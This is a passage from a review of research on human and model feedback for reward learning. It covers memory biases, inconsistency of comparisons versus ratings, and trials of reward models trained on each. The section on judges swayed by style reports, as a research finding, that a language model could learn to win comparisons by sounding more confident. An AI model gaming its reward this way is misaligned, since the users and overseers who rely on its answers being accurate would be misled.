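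Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, are more cautious about duration neglect. They point out that someone who takes full account of duration could still prefer the longer series if they also care about the final trend. Adding the last change to the sum gives 15 + 3 = 18 for the first series and 19 − 4 = 15 for the second. They also argue that leaving duration out of a rating can be sensible. If a friend asks how good the Grand Canyon was, a two-week stay is no reason to rate it higher than a two-day one. In their four experiments, some ways of answering, including explicit comparison, made people pay more attention to duration, which is a modest point in favour of comparisons.

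Later research generally supports the peak-end rule but finds limits to where it applies. The meta-analysis *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effects of an experience's duration or beginning. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports that the peak, the end and the average each helped predict how people remembered a demanding mental task, but the total did not. Mah and Bernstein (2019) found little evidence for the rule with small, simple positive experiences. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews earlier research that found weaker effects for everyday events and after long delays. For example, judgments of whole days depended mostly on the average moment. Back (2025) reports that the wording of the question also matters.

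These peak and end effects may or may not carry over to comparisons of robot clips. Labelers answer almost immediately, when the effects are strongest. But a robot's gait is much less intense than pain, and labelers are judging how well the robot moves rather than how an experience felt.

### What this would do to a reward model

Suppose a robot limps through all four steps of one clip, with a reward of −1 per step. In another clip it walks well except for a wobble on the second step, which has a reward of −3. The totals are −4 and −3, so the second clip is better. A viewer who averages the worst and last moments scores the limp −1 and the wobble −1.5, and chooses the limp. A reward model that sums over steps can fit that choice only by penalising one wobble more than four steps of limping. The agent may then learn to limp all the time to avoid an occasional wobble.

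When people give extra weight to the ending, it does less harm if the program cuts clips at random. Each kind of movement then appears at the end about as often as anywhere else, so the extra weight mostly adds noise. It causes bias if some events usually come last, such as a fall that ends the episode.

Duration neglect can't affect comparisons between equally long clips, but it could undermine attempts to determine the constant in the rewards from clips of different lengths. Those attempts only work if viewers take the extra steps into account. If they judge a long, mediocre clip by its best moment and its ending, the program will learn the wrong constant.

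People may also have a good reason to care about endings. The last frame of a clip shows whether the agent is about to reach its goal or hit a wall, so the regret model also predicts that the ending will matter. To separate the two explanations, an experiment could show viewers two routes with the same start, finish, length and total reward, one with a coin near the beginning and the other with a coin near the end. The partial return and regret models both predict an even split, whereas the peak-end rule predicts a preference for the late coin.

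A brief search found no study that directly tested the peak-end rule on comparisons of agent clips, though one may exist. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) warns that the effect could bias judgments of trajectory videos. As a precaution, the study played the videos in a continuous loop with no time limit, but the paper presents this as only a partial remedy.

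The nearest recent evidence comes from *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026), which used 876 corrections of a robot arm from a study of 120 people to compare two accounts of how the value of the robot's behaviour changes before someone intervenes. In one, the value falls steadily. In the other, loosely inspired by the peak-end rule, it rises to a peak and then drops. The steady decline predicted the moment of intervention better, with an average error of 0.94 seconds compared with 1.11. This is weak evidence about the peak-end rule itself, because deciding when to interrupt a robot is different from judging a finished clip.

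### Models with unequal weights

A reward model can allow for such habits by giving each step of the clip its own weight:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Suppose a stumble has a reward of −2 and comes at the start of one three-step clip and the end of another. If every step has equal weight, the clips have the same score and the model predicts an even split. If the weights are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the scores are −1 and −3, and the model predicts that people will choose the clip with the early stumble 88 percent of the time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2023 model by Kim and others that uses a weighted sum and also lets the reward for a step depend on what came before it.

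The designer then has to decide whether to use the weights when training the agent. If viewers emphasise endings merely because they remember them better, the agent should train on the rewards alone. If they do so because the ending shows what will happen next, leaving out the weights omits part of the goal. The designer may not be able to tell from the choices which is the case.

Researchers can learn more by asking people why they preferred one trajectory. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people choose between two clips with the same start, goal and obstacles, then mark the reasons for their choice. The reward model learns to predict both the choice and the reasons, although it still adds up a reward for each step. Reasons can help show that a viewer cared about safety rather than speed, but they are less likely to reveal that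 memory distorted the choice. In the cold-water experiment, for example, most of the students said after choosing that the longer trial had caused them less discomfort overall.

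## Evidence that comparisons are themselves inconsistent

People who compare the same two items twice often change their answer. The Bradley-Terry model depends on this inconsistency to estimate how far apart the items' scores are. Other inconsistencies are more harmful, either because no set of scores can reproduce them or because they push everyone's answers in the same direction.

### Asking the same question twice

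In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, people compared chatbot responses to their own past queries. One response in each pair drew on stored information about the person and the other did not. Ten participants returned after three days and made 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier answers:

| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
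| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both together | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If people depart from their usual answers at random, they gave their usual answers about 80 percent of the time. But the sample is small, so the margin of error on the overall figure is about 11 percentage points, even ignoring that only ten people took part. The gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so someone who switched from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent despite barely changing their mind.

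The researchers still thought the slight preferences too unstable to use, so they kept only the strong ones for their reward model, 291 of the 673 judgments that favoured one response. This makes the data more repeatable but removes the close calls that help a Bradley-Terry model estimate small differences.

In a larger test, Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025) gave 220 people in Germany the same survey twice, two weeks apart (*Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*). One question was a choice between being dead and living in the worst state of health and wellbeing that the survey could describe. About 83 percent of people made the same choice both times.

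Participants then placed the option they preferred on a scale from 0 to 100. The number calculated from this answer was far less stable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.12. This statistic is close to 1 when repeated measurements match and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Some of the instability came from the choice itself, because anyone who switched their choice was placing a different option on the scale the second time. The result therefore favours choices over numbers less than it seems to. Relative judgments were sometimes unstable too. When participants ranked nine health and wellbeing problems, only 42 percent put the same one at the top both times.

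### The same test for ratings

Two medical studies retested people on both ratings and pairwise choices, with opposite results. Bijlenga, Birnie and colleagues (2011), in *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons*, asked 81 people to judge descriptions of complicated pregnancies and their outcomes for mother and baby. Participants rated single descriptions from 0 to 100 and chose the better of two, then repeated a few of each task after 3 to 16 days. Ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.69, while choices had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of only 0.25. Participants described the choices as easy and the ratings as somewhat harder, even though their choices were less repeatable.

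The intraclass correlation and kappa are not directly comparable. A rater who remembers only that healthy babies score high and sick babies score low will get a good intraclass correlation, whereas kappa falls if the pairs are closely matched. We can roughly compare them by estimating how often each format would preserve the order of two descriptions. If the ratings are normally distributed, an intraclass correlation of 0.69 implies that two rounds of ratings would put a random pair in the same order about 74 percent of the time. If the choices split evenly, a kappa of 0.25 means that people repeated them about 62 percent of the time. Ratings are still more consistent on this measure, but each person repeated very few pairs, and those pairs may have been harder than random ones.

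Comparisons were on average more consistent than ratings in *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*, by Hoeijmakers, Martens and colleagues (2024). Six doctors judged the quality of CT scans with a five-point scale and with paired choices, then judged 25 of the scans again at least two weeks later. The doctors' intraclass correlations averaged 0.53 for the rankings from comparisons and 0.32 for ratings. Four doctors were clearly more consistent with comparisons, one was about equally consistent with both, and one did much worse with comparisons.

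Each ranking of 50 scans used about 220 comparisons, so a scan's rank depended on about nine choices, while its rating depended on one answer. The larger number of judgements favoured comparisons, as it did in the study of paintings. But the rating scale also hid differences that the doctors could see. One doctor gave nearly every scan a 4 and still ranked the scans consistently in both sessions. A coarse rating scale can therefore be a poor choice when the items are all fairly good.

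The best figure for robot clips is still the 79 percent consistency that Lyu and colleagues found with a plain interface and repeats within one session. Individual rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, but with only ten repeated pairs per person, chance alone would produce about 13 points even if everyone were equally consistent. Identifying careless labelers therefore requires many more than ten repeats per person.

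### Choices that go in circles

A person could answer every pair the same way each time and still have preferences that fit no scale. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky tested this with five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
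| D | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the shaded part of a disc. The discs for neighbouring gambles look almost the same, so a person may decide by the prize and choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The discs for A and E are visibly different, so the same person may then choose E over A, and the choices form a cycle. If people made each of the first four choices 70 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that they choose A over E 97 percent of the time.

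Tversky found such circles in most of the eight students who completed the experiment. But he had picked them from a group of 18 because they showed signs of the pattern in a first session, so the experiment shows that circles can occur, not that they are common. In *Statistical Issues in Measurement* (1985), Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed his data with a more suitable test and found a significant violation of transitivity for only one of the eight. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober ran a similar experiment with 18 people. Almost all the choices were compatible with each person having a consistent order of preference at any moment, but one that changes over time.

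True circles therefore seem to be rare in individuals, at least for simple gambles. The mechanism could still matter when an agent changes gradually. Suppose each new version of a walking robot is a little faster and slightly less stable than the last. A labeler who compares neighbouring versions may choose the faster one every time, but prefer the first version to the tenth because the tenth is plainly about to fall. Comparing some clips from widely separated versions would reveal the inconsistency, but a program that assumes transitivity to save effort would miss it. The CT study's program, for example, cut 1,225 possible comparisons to about 220 by skipping pairs whose answers it could infer from earlier ones.

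### Judging items together and alone

People's preferences can also depend on whether they see the options together. Christopher Hsee demonstrated this in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996) by asking people how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. Some saw both dictionaries and others saw only one:

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
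| Condition | Like new | Torn cover, otherwise like new |
| Average price when people saw both | $19 | $27 |
| Average price when people saw one | $24 | $20 |

Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. When people see both dictionaries, they can easily judge the number of entries, and it outweighs the cover. People named a price in both conditions, so the reversal came from whether they saw one dictionary or both, not from a switch between ratings and choices. A designer could also make features easier to judge by showing two clips together and asking for a rating of each.

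Seeing both dictionaries was probably better in this case, because the owner benefits from the extra entries. But comparing two options side by side can also make people overestimate how much a difference will matter to someone who experiences only one of them, which Hsee and Zhang (2004) call distinction bias. A robot that walks 5 percent faster may win most comparisons, even though its owner, who never sees the slower version, would hardly notice the speed but would be annoyed by a rattle. Labelers read two chatbot answers where a user usually reads one, so they may give too much weight to differences that users don't notice. Checking for this requires showing some people single items.

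### Even splits that hide a large difference

Labelers can also miss a difference that matters a great deal. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (July 2026), Xing models this by multiplying the true difference in value by the attention people pay to it:

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The default covers influences unrelated to value, such as the order or format of the answers. Suppose one medical answer contains a dangerous error and is worse by 4 points. With no default and an attention of 1, 98 percent of readers choose the safe answer. If hurrying lowers their attention to 0.05, the log-odds fall to 0.2 and only 55 percent choose it. Readers with an attention of 1 would split the same way over two answers that differ by only 0.2. The Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs a difference of 0.2, and more votes under the same conditions generally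 won't distinguish them.

Giving some readers more time or a list of sources might show whether the difference between the answers was hidden. If the share choosing the safe answer then rises well above 55 percent, the difference was hidden. Xing also suggests recording how long people take to choose. In an existing dataset of 31,854 choices between tilted bars, 25 people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target angle and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times may be less helpful for written answers, because a reader who overlooks an error can choose quickly.

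When attention varies between pairs, it can leave a pattern in the votes that no set of scores can reproduce. In the following example, adapted from Xing, A is truly better than B and B is truly better than C, but people notice the difference between B and C most easily:

| Choice | Share of votes | Observed log-odds | Best-fitting scores predict | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.33 |
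| B over C | 73% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| C over A | 45% | −0.20 | −0.53 | 0.33 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, but here they add up to 1.0. The best-fitting scores spread this error equally over the three pairs and rank B above A, even though A won a majority against both B and C. The majorities don't form a cycle, so a "cyclic component" in this sense is a milder inconsistency than Tversky's.

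To measure the component, Xing squares the left-over amounts, adds them up and divides the total by the sum of the squared log-odds. In the example, this is 0.33 / 1.08, or 31 percent. With real data, pairs that received more votes are given more weight.

Xing applied this measure to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic component was 4.2 percent. Chance produces some of this, because a finite number of votes never matches the true percentages exactly. Xing therefore fitted a Bradley-Terry model and used it to generate 2,000 artificial sets of votes, in which any cyclic component arose by chance. The cyclic component averaged 2.5 percent across these sets, and only 0.8 percent of them reached 4.2 percent.

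The excess is small and depends partly on how the analysis treats ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each side raises the *p*-value from 0.008 to 0.06. Xing estimates that the Bradley-Terry model loses only about 0.001 bits of information per vote once sampling noise is removed, so the model describes these votes well.

Limited attention may not be the cause of the cycles either, as Xing acknowledges, because pooling votes from different people and prompts can also produce them. For example, a third of voters might rank three models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Every voter is consistent, but the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one.

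Bradley-Terry would give these three models equal scores. Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons* describes an alternative in which an agent learns directly from comparisons by treating them as the payoffs of a game between two players, each trying to produce the preferred option. In this example, the solution is to choose each model a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors.

### Whether the first or second option has an advantage

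In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested order effects with 94 people, who either read pairs of chatbot responses or heard them as speech. The responses in each pair came one after the other, in varied order. Participants rated each response from 1 to 100, then chose a winner or declared a tie. They rated the second response an estimated 2.6 points higher than the first, and the effect did not differ significantly between text and speech.

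This is indirect evidence about paired choices, because the researchers measured the effect in the ratings. The effect, a shift of 2.6 points, is also small compared with the differences that decided most choices. When people picked a winner, their ratings differed by an average of 42 points for text and 28 for speech. When they declared a tie, the average difference was between 3 and 4 points. A 2.6-point shift could therefore turn a tie into a win but would rarely reverse a clear preference.

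*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no bias in annotators' choices towards the first or second text response. Position can have a much larger effect when the options do not otherwise differ. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none mentioned its position as a reason.

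Designers can deal with order effects fairly easily by randomising which option comes first. Suppose clip A leads by 1.0 on the reward scale and being shown second adds 0.3 to a clip's score. People will choose A 79 percent of the time when it comes second and 67 percent when it comes first. Randomising the order gives an average of 72.7 percent, almost the same as the 73.1 percent expected without an order effect.

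### Answers without a settled preference

Some labelers may have no stable preference to report. In Wu's experiment, 50 people chose between chatbot responses and then explained their choices. Four times per participant, the page after a choice presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants noticed only 9 percent of these 200 swaps. One participant rejected an answer describing Lucifer as a planet, then praised it as "specific and accurate" after the swap.

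The experiment didn't test whether participants would choose differently if asked again, because the swaps came after they had chosen. Participants also had to rely on memory, since the second page no longer showed both responses. Still, the results show that a plausible explanation for a choice is weak evidence of a firm preference.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether annotations express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. Their own evidence comes from ratings, not comparisons. In one dataset, they found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's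 routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues judged that people had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had constructed one on the spot in another 14. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The 44 cases were selected because their scores differed, so these counts describe unstable answers, not annotations in general.

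They accept that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes more direct. But a forced choice can also hide the lack of a preference. Someone who doesn't care which of two greetings a chatbot uses still has to pick one, and the program records that choice like any other. A "no preference" option or repeated questions would help identify such answers.

Survey researchers have long dealt with such problems. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) argues that RLHF is partly survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgments, and partly content moderation, because it determines what a model may say. The paper finds that current practice falls short of survey standards, such as defining whose opinions a survey represents and checking that its questions measure what they should.

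They also point out that developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour and then filter out or merge disagreements. Consistent answers may therefore show only that raters followed the instructions. That is what a designer wants when the task is to make a robot move to the right, but it is a problem if the designer presents the result as what people in general prefer.

### Random errors and shared biases

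Many of these faults affect ratings too. In *Comparison Between the Likert Scale and the Visual Analog Scale*, people rated 3D models of repaired cleft lips twice, two weeks apart, and their two sets of ratings showed only slight to fair agreement on both scales. Ratings also drift and depend on the items that came before. Evidence that comparisons are inconsistent is therefore not, by itself, a reason to switch to ratings.

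Averaging removes much of the random error in either format. In the text and speech study, the reliability of one person's ratings was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for speech. Averaging about nine people's ratings raised it to 0.74 and 0.81. Yet the average ratings for text and speech favoured the same response on only 53 of 100 prompts. Some of this disagreement was noise, since the two groups agreed more often when the winner was clear. But the medium also changed people's preferences on particular prompts, and adding raters would not remove that effect.

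Ghafouri and colleagues give another reason to doubt that errors always cancel. In a dataset where annotators rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of the annotators gave scores 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The limits of the scale may explain part of this, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Inconsistent annotators might then be more lenient without being less accurate, in which case removing them would introduce bias.

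How much labeling errors affect a reward model depends on which answers they change. If labelers reverse 30 percent of their answers at random, a 73 percent majority for the better clip falls to 59 percent, which is still a majority. Wu trained reward models on a public dataset after reversing some of its labels. Reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the clearest preferences changed which response a small reward model favoured in 23 percent of cases. Reversing the 30 percent with the closest preferences changed it in 40 percent of cases. Reversing half of all labels at random, which leaves no information about quality, changed it in 44 percent. Real labelers would not get every close pair wrong, so this is an extreme case, but close pairs are the ones that a habit shared by labelers is most likely to decide.

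## Trials of reward models and scoring methods that use ratings, comparisons or both

In most of the matched studies, people agreed more closely when they compared items than when they rated them. This helps a designer only if training on the comparisons also produces a better reward model, and it may not. A reward model learns from features that many examples share, so independent labeling errors tend to cancel out, and a difference in agreement may shrink or vanish in training. The fitting method also matters. R4 almost doubled the Hopper agents' score using the same human ratings as the older method.

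### Language-model responses with both kinds of label

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) ran what they describe as the first comparison of the two approaches on properly matched data. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and rated each on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses as invalid but not declare a tie. Three to five people usually labeled each pair.

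Agreement on the raw comparisons was 0.489, measured by a kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The researchers then kept the three most similar answers for each pair. They dropped the 10 percent of pairs on which even those three were far apart, and another 22 percent on which the average preference rounded to zero. Agreement rose to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings. But keeping the answers that agree is bound to raise agreement, so the final figure is weak evidence of how well people compare.

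The strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, unsurprisingly, since the annotators had just rated both responses when they compared them. Even so, they showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the comparisons captured differences smaller than one step of the rating scale.

### Matched training of the reward models

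Wang and colleagues trained every reward model from the same language model, which had 70 billion parameters. The regression models learned to predict the ratings by minimising squared error. The Bradley-Terry models learned from the comparisons in one of three ways. Let *d* be the winner's reward minus the loser's, let *m* be 1, 2 or 3 for the three strengths of preference, and let σ be the logistic function:

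regular loss = −log σ(d)

margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

scaled loss = −m · log σ(d)

The table shows how hard one answer pushes the two rewards apart under each loss.

| Winner's current lead | Person's answer | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Slightly better | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | Much better | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 4.0 | Slightly better | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 4.0 | Much better | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

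The regular loss ignores the strength of the preference. The margin loss treats "much better" as a lead of at least three reward units and trains the model to reach that lead. The scaled loss doesn't assume a lead of any particular size, but counts each "much better" comparison three times.

The researchers tested the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should give the better of two responses the higher score:

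| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then regular Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then margin Bradley-Terry | 93.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

Moving the last model's weights further in the direction they had already changed then raised its score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models in October 2024. That record is now out of date, but the differences between the rows are still informative.

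The best purely Bradley-Terry model and the regression model differ by only 0.3 points. If every task counted equally, each score would have a standard error of about half a point, so the difference is too small to separate the models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels, including the strength of each preference. The regular Bradley-Terry model, which ignores preference strength, finished 1.5 points behind regression. The two differed more on some types of task. Regular Bradley-Terry did better than regression on reasoning tasks (97.9 against 95.8) and worse on difficult chat questions (80.3 against 84.2).

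Training on both kinds of label scored 0.7 points higher than regression alone, but only with the scaled loss. The researchers attribute the gain to complementary information in the two datasets, though they also raise the possibility that a model already trained on ratings is simply a better starting point. Ratings could not replace the comparisons, since Bradley-Terry models did relatively poorly in early experiments when the researchers derived the comparisons from differences in ratings.

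A developer can use the regression model to discard every response below a fixed standard, because its scores usually stay between 0 and 4 and a 3 means "mostly helpful". The best Bradley-Terry model gave rewards between −33.5 and 2.7, which are meaningful only relative to the rewards for other responses to the same prompt. RewardBench doesn't measure this advantage of the regression model, because every RewardBench task is a choice between two responses.

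### Robot videos with contradictory labels

Ratings and comparisons conflicted far more often in *TrustRoboReward*, a robot study by a different team, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026). Its training labels came from GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model that can process images. The model scored each video from 1 to 5 for progress on the task, and separately picked the better of two videos of the same task or declared a tie. It also scored and compared answers to questions about the videos. In 20.15 percent of the pairs with both kinds of label, the item with the higher score lost the comparison.

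This describes one model's behaviour and is only indirect evidence about human psychology. People labelled the 7,030 test examples and corrected the rare cases in which the model's comparisons formed a cycle, such as ranking A above B, B above C and C above A.

The team's correction, isotonic regression, trusts the comparisons and changes the scores as little as possible to fit them. In the paper's example, four items, here called A, B, C and D, have scores of 2, 1, 5 and 3:

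1. The comparisons put the items in order from worst to best: B, D, A, C.
2. In that order, the scores are 1, 3, 2, 5. They should never fall, but they drop from 3 to 2 between D and A.
3. The program replaces those two scores with their average, giving 1, 2.5, 2.5, 5. No other scores in a permitted order have a smaller total squared change.
4. It rounds halves up to get whole numbers: 1, 3, 3, 5.

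The only lasting change is that A's score rises from 2 to 3. The method removes every reversal from the training data, but partly by creating ties. A and D have equal corrected scores, even though A ranked above D in the comparisons.

Wang, Zhan and colleagues prove that, before rounding, the correction never moves the scores further from the truth if the comparisons are right. For example, if the true scores of B, D, A and C are 1, 2, 3 and 5, the correction reduces the total squared error from 2 to 0.5. But if the original scores were perfect and the comparison between D and A was wrong, the correction introduces an error of 0.5.

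They trust the comparisons more because these match people's judgments better. On 1,000 test examples, the choices of their final 4-billion-parameter model had a rank correlation of 0.55 with people's preferences, compared with 0.42 for its scores. The other models in the test showed the same pattern. However, the human answers were also preference ratings, which may have favoured the pairwise format.

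Correcting the labels had a much larger effect on consistency than on accuracy:

| Model and training | Overall accuracy | Agreement between its scores and its choices |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, original labels | 77.1 | 64.8 |
| 4 billion parameters, corrected scores | 78.0 | 71.9 |
| 8 billion parameters, original labels | 77.2 | 63.7 |
| 8 billion parameters, corrected scores | 77.5 | 73.6 |

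Even the small gain in accuracy may not come from the correction, because the models with corrected scores also went through an extra stage of reinforcement learning on the rewritten examples. Without that stage, the smaller model's accuracy was 76.6, slightly below that of the model trained on the original labels. No model in the study received the extra stage with the original scores, so the study can't separate the two effects.

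Adding comparisons to the training data seems to have mattered more than reconciling them with the scores. RoboReward, an earlier 4-billion-parameter model trained only on scores, chose correctly in 63 percent of test pairs. The model trained on both kinds of label, before any correction, chose correctly in 81 percent. Their accuracy at scoring single items was almost the same, at 72.6 and 73.2. Their training data also differed in other ways, but the results suggest that adding comparisons mainly improved the model's ability to compare items.

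### Comparisons that magnify style

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about which format to trust. It tested whether a change of style could sway four openly available language models acting as judges. The judges first evaluated two responses, either by choosing one directly or by scoring each from 1 to 7. A program then rewrote the losing response in a more confident, more elaborate or more flattering style, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its mistakes, and the judges evaluated the pair again.

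| Change to the losing response | Preference reversed, direct choices | Preference reversed, separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| More confident | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More elaborate | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

In a second test, both responses obeyed the same formatting rules, which a program could check. The judges were told to consider only those rules, so the right answer was always a tie. When scoring the responses, they gave both the same score in 85 to 93 percent of cases. When comparing them directly, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of cases, although the instructions explicitly allowed ties.

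A third experiment makes it less likely that scores look robust merely because they are insensitive to quality. A judge that gave every response a 6, for example, would be unaffected by style but would also miss every bad response. In the experiment, one response followed all three formatting rules and the other broke one, two or three of them. When Tripathi and colleagues made the faulty response more confident, direct choices became much less accurate, especially if it had broken only one or two rules. The accuracy of the scores hardly changed.

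The judges were models from 2024 with at most 72 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to current models. No people took part, but the mechanism resembles the distinction bias found in people, in that an unimportant difference decides the choice when the responses are otherwise equal.

This suggests a way to reconcile the two studies of model judges. The robot videos often differed in how much of the task the robot had completed, and a direct comparison could make that clearer. Many of the rewritten responses differed from the alternatives in little except style. Comparisons may therefore help when the options differ in substance and do harm when they don't, although neither study tested this directly. If so, discarding the pairs with an average preference of zero, as the HelpSteer2 researchers did, would remove many of the choices that style is most likely to decide.

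One risk in training is that a language model can learn to win comparisons by sounding more confident. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the responses of the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard in a more confident style. Those models climbed considerably in the ranking when it was based on direct choices between responses, but shifted less when it was based on scores.

### Sliders in place of buttons

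The HelpSteer2 results suggest that the strength of a preference is worth recording. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, recorded it by giving people a slider between two robot trajectories, where the middle means no preference and the ends mean a strong preference.

Their model assumes that the slider moves in proportion to the difference in reward until it reaches the end. Suppose the largest possible difference between two trajectories is 10, and a person pushes the slider all the way once the difference reaches 7. A difference of 3.5 then puts the slider halfway to the end. A plain choice would only show which trajectory was better, while the slider also shows, with some random error, that the difference is half of what this person needs to push it all the way. People reach the end at different points, so the program estimates that point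 along with the reward.

In a simulated driving task, sliders produced better reward estimates than a choice between left, right and about equal. After 20 well-chosen questions, the estimate's alignment with the true reward was 0.86 with sliders and 0.77 with choices, where 1 is perfect. However, the simulated users answered according to the slider model, with a noise level of only 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

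The researchers then ran two studies in which people taught a robot to serve a drink. Participants answered ten questions in each format and watched the resulting behaviour.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 14 |
| How the program chose the pairs | At random | By information gain |
| Better at predicting ten further answers | Slider | Slider |
| Which resulting behaviour people rated higher | Choice, by an insignificant margin | Slider, by an insignificant margin |
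| Easier to use | Choice | Choice |

The first row of results is the strongest evidence for sliders, but the ten further answers were also given with sliders, which may have favoured that format. Better prediction also didn't lead to behaviour that people clearly liked more. Wilde and colleagues suggest that a more complex task might show a difference.

Real people were also much noisier than the simulated ones. The researchers set the noise level at 0.35, based on pilot trials. With that much noise, someone who means to put the slider at 0.3 will end up on the wrong side of the middle about 16 percent of the time. This fits the laboratory finding that people judge the direction of a difference much better than its size. A slider still seems to add information if the program treats its position as approximate.

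### Ratings as fixed points

A slider shows how far apart two items are but not whether both are good. A few ratings can supply that level. In the painting study, where comparisons had produced the higher agreement, Zhao and colleagues used the ratings in two steps. After each round of Elo updates, the program moved every reference painting part of the way towards a target based on its average rating:

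new score = old score + α · (target − old score)

If the old score is 1,560, the target is 1,500 and α is 0.5, the new score is 1,530. A single curve then converted the scores *q* for all categories to the five-point scale:

rating = 1 + 4 · σ(aq + b)

The program fitted *a* and *b* to the reference paintings. A painting with aq + b = 0 gets a 3, and one with aq + b = 1 gets a 3.9. The curve keeps every value between 1 and 5 and puts all three categories on a common scale. The two scoring methods with fixed points match more closely partly because both pulled the same paintings towards the same targets.

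Zhao and colleagues also tested what kind of self-generated labels a model should be trained on to score paintings. The model compared every pair among 50 paintings, then compared each remaining painting with ten of those 50. This took about 31,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair among all the paintings would have taken 4.5 million. The researchers converted the results into scores and trained the same model to predict them from a single painting.

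| Labels used for training | Rank correlation with the experts' scores |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.504 |
| The model's own ratings | 0.557 |
| Majority votes over its comparisons | 0.628 |
| Scores derived from its comparisons | 0.709 |

Here the comparisons did produce the better scorer. But the order of the experts' scores came mainly from comparisons, so the test may have favoured a model trained on them. As with the robot videos, the training labels came from a model, not from people.

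### Rating everything, then comparing the best

Two methods from 2026 use ratings for coarse sorting and comparisons for close contenders. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines the formats by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary borderline item, much as White and colleagues did for robot clips. The program learns the borderline item's score along with all the others. If the comparisons put clip A 1.0 above clip B, and A's ratings put it 1.0 above the borderline, then clip B must be on the borderline, even if nobody has rated it.

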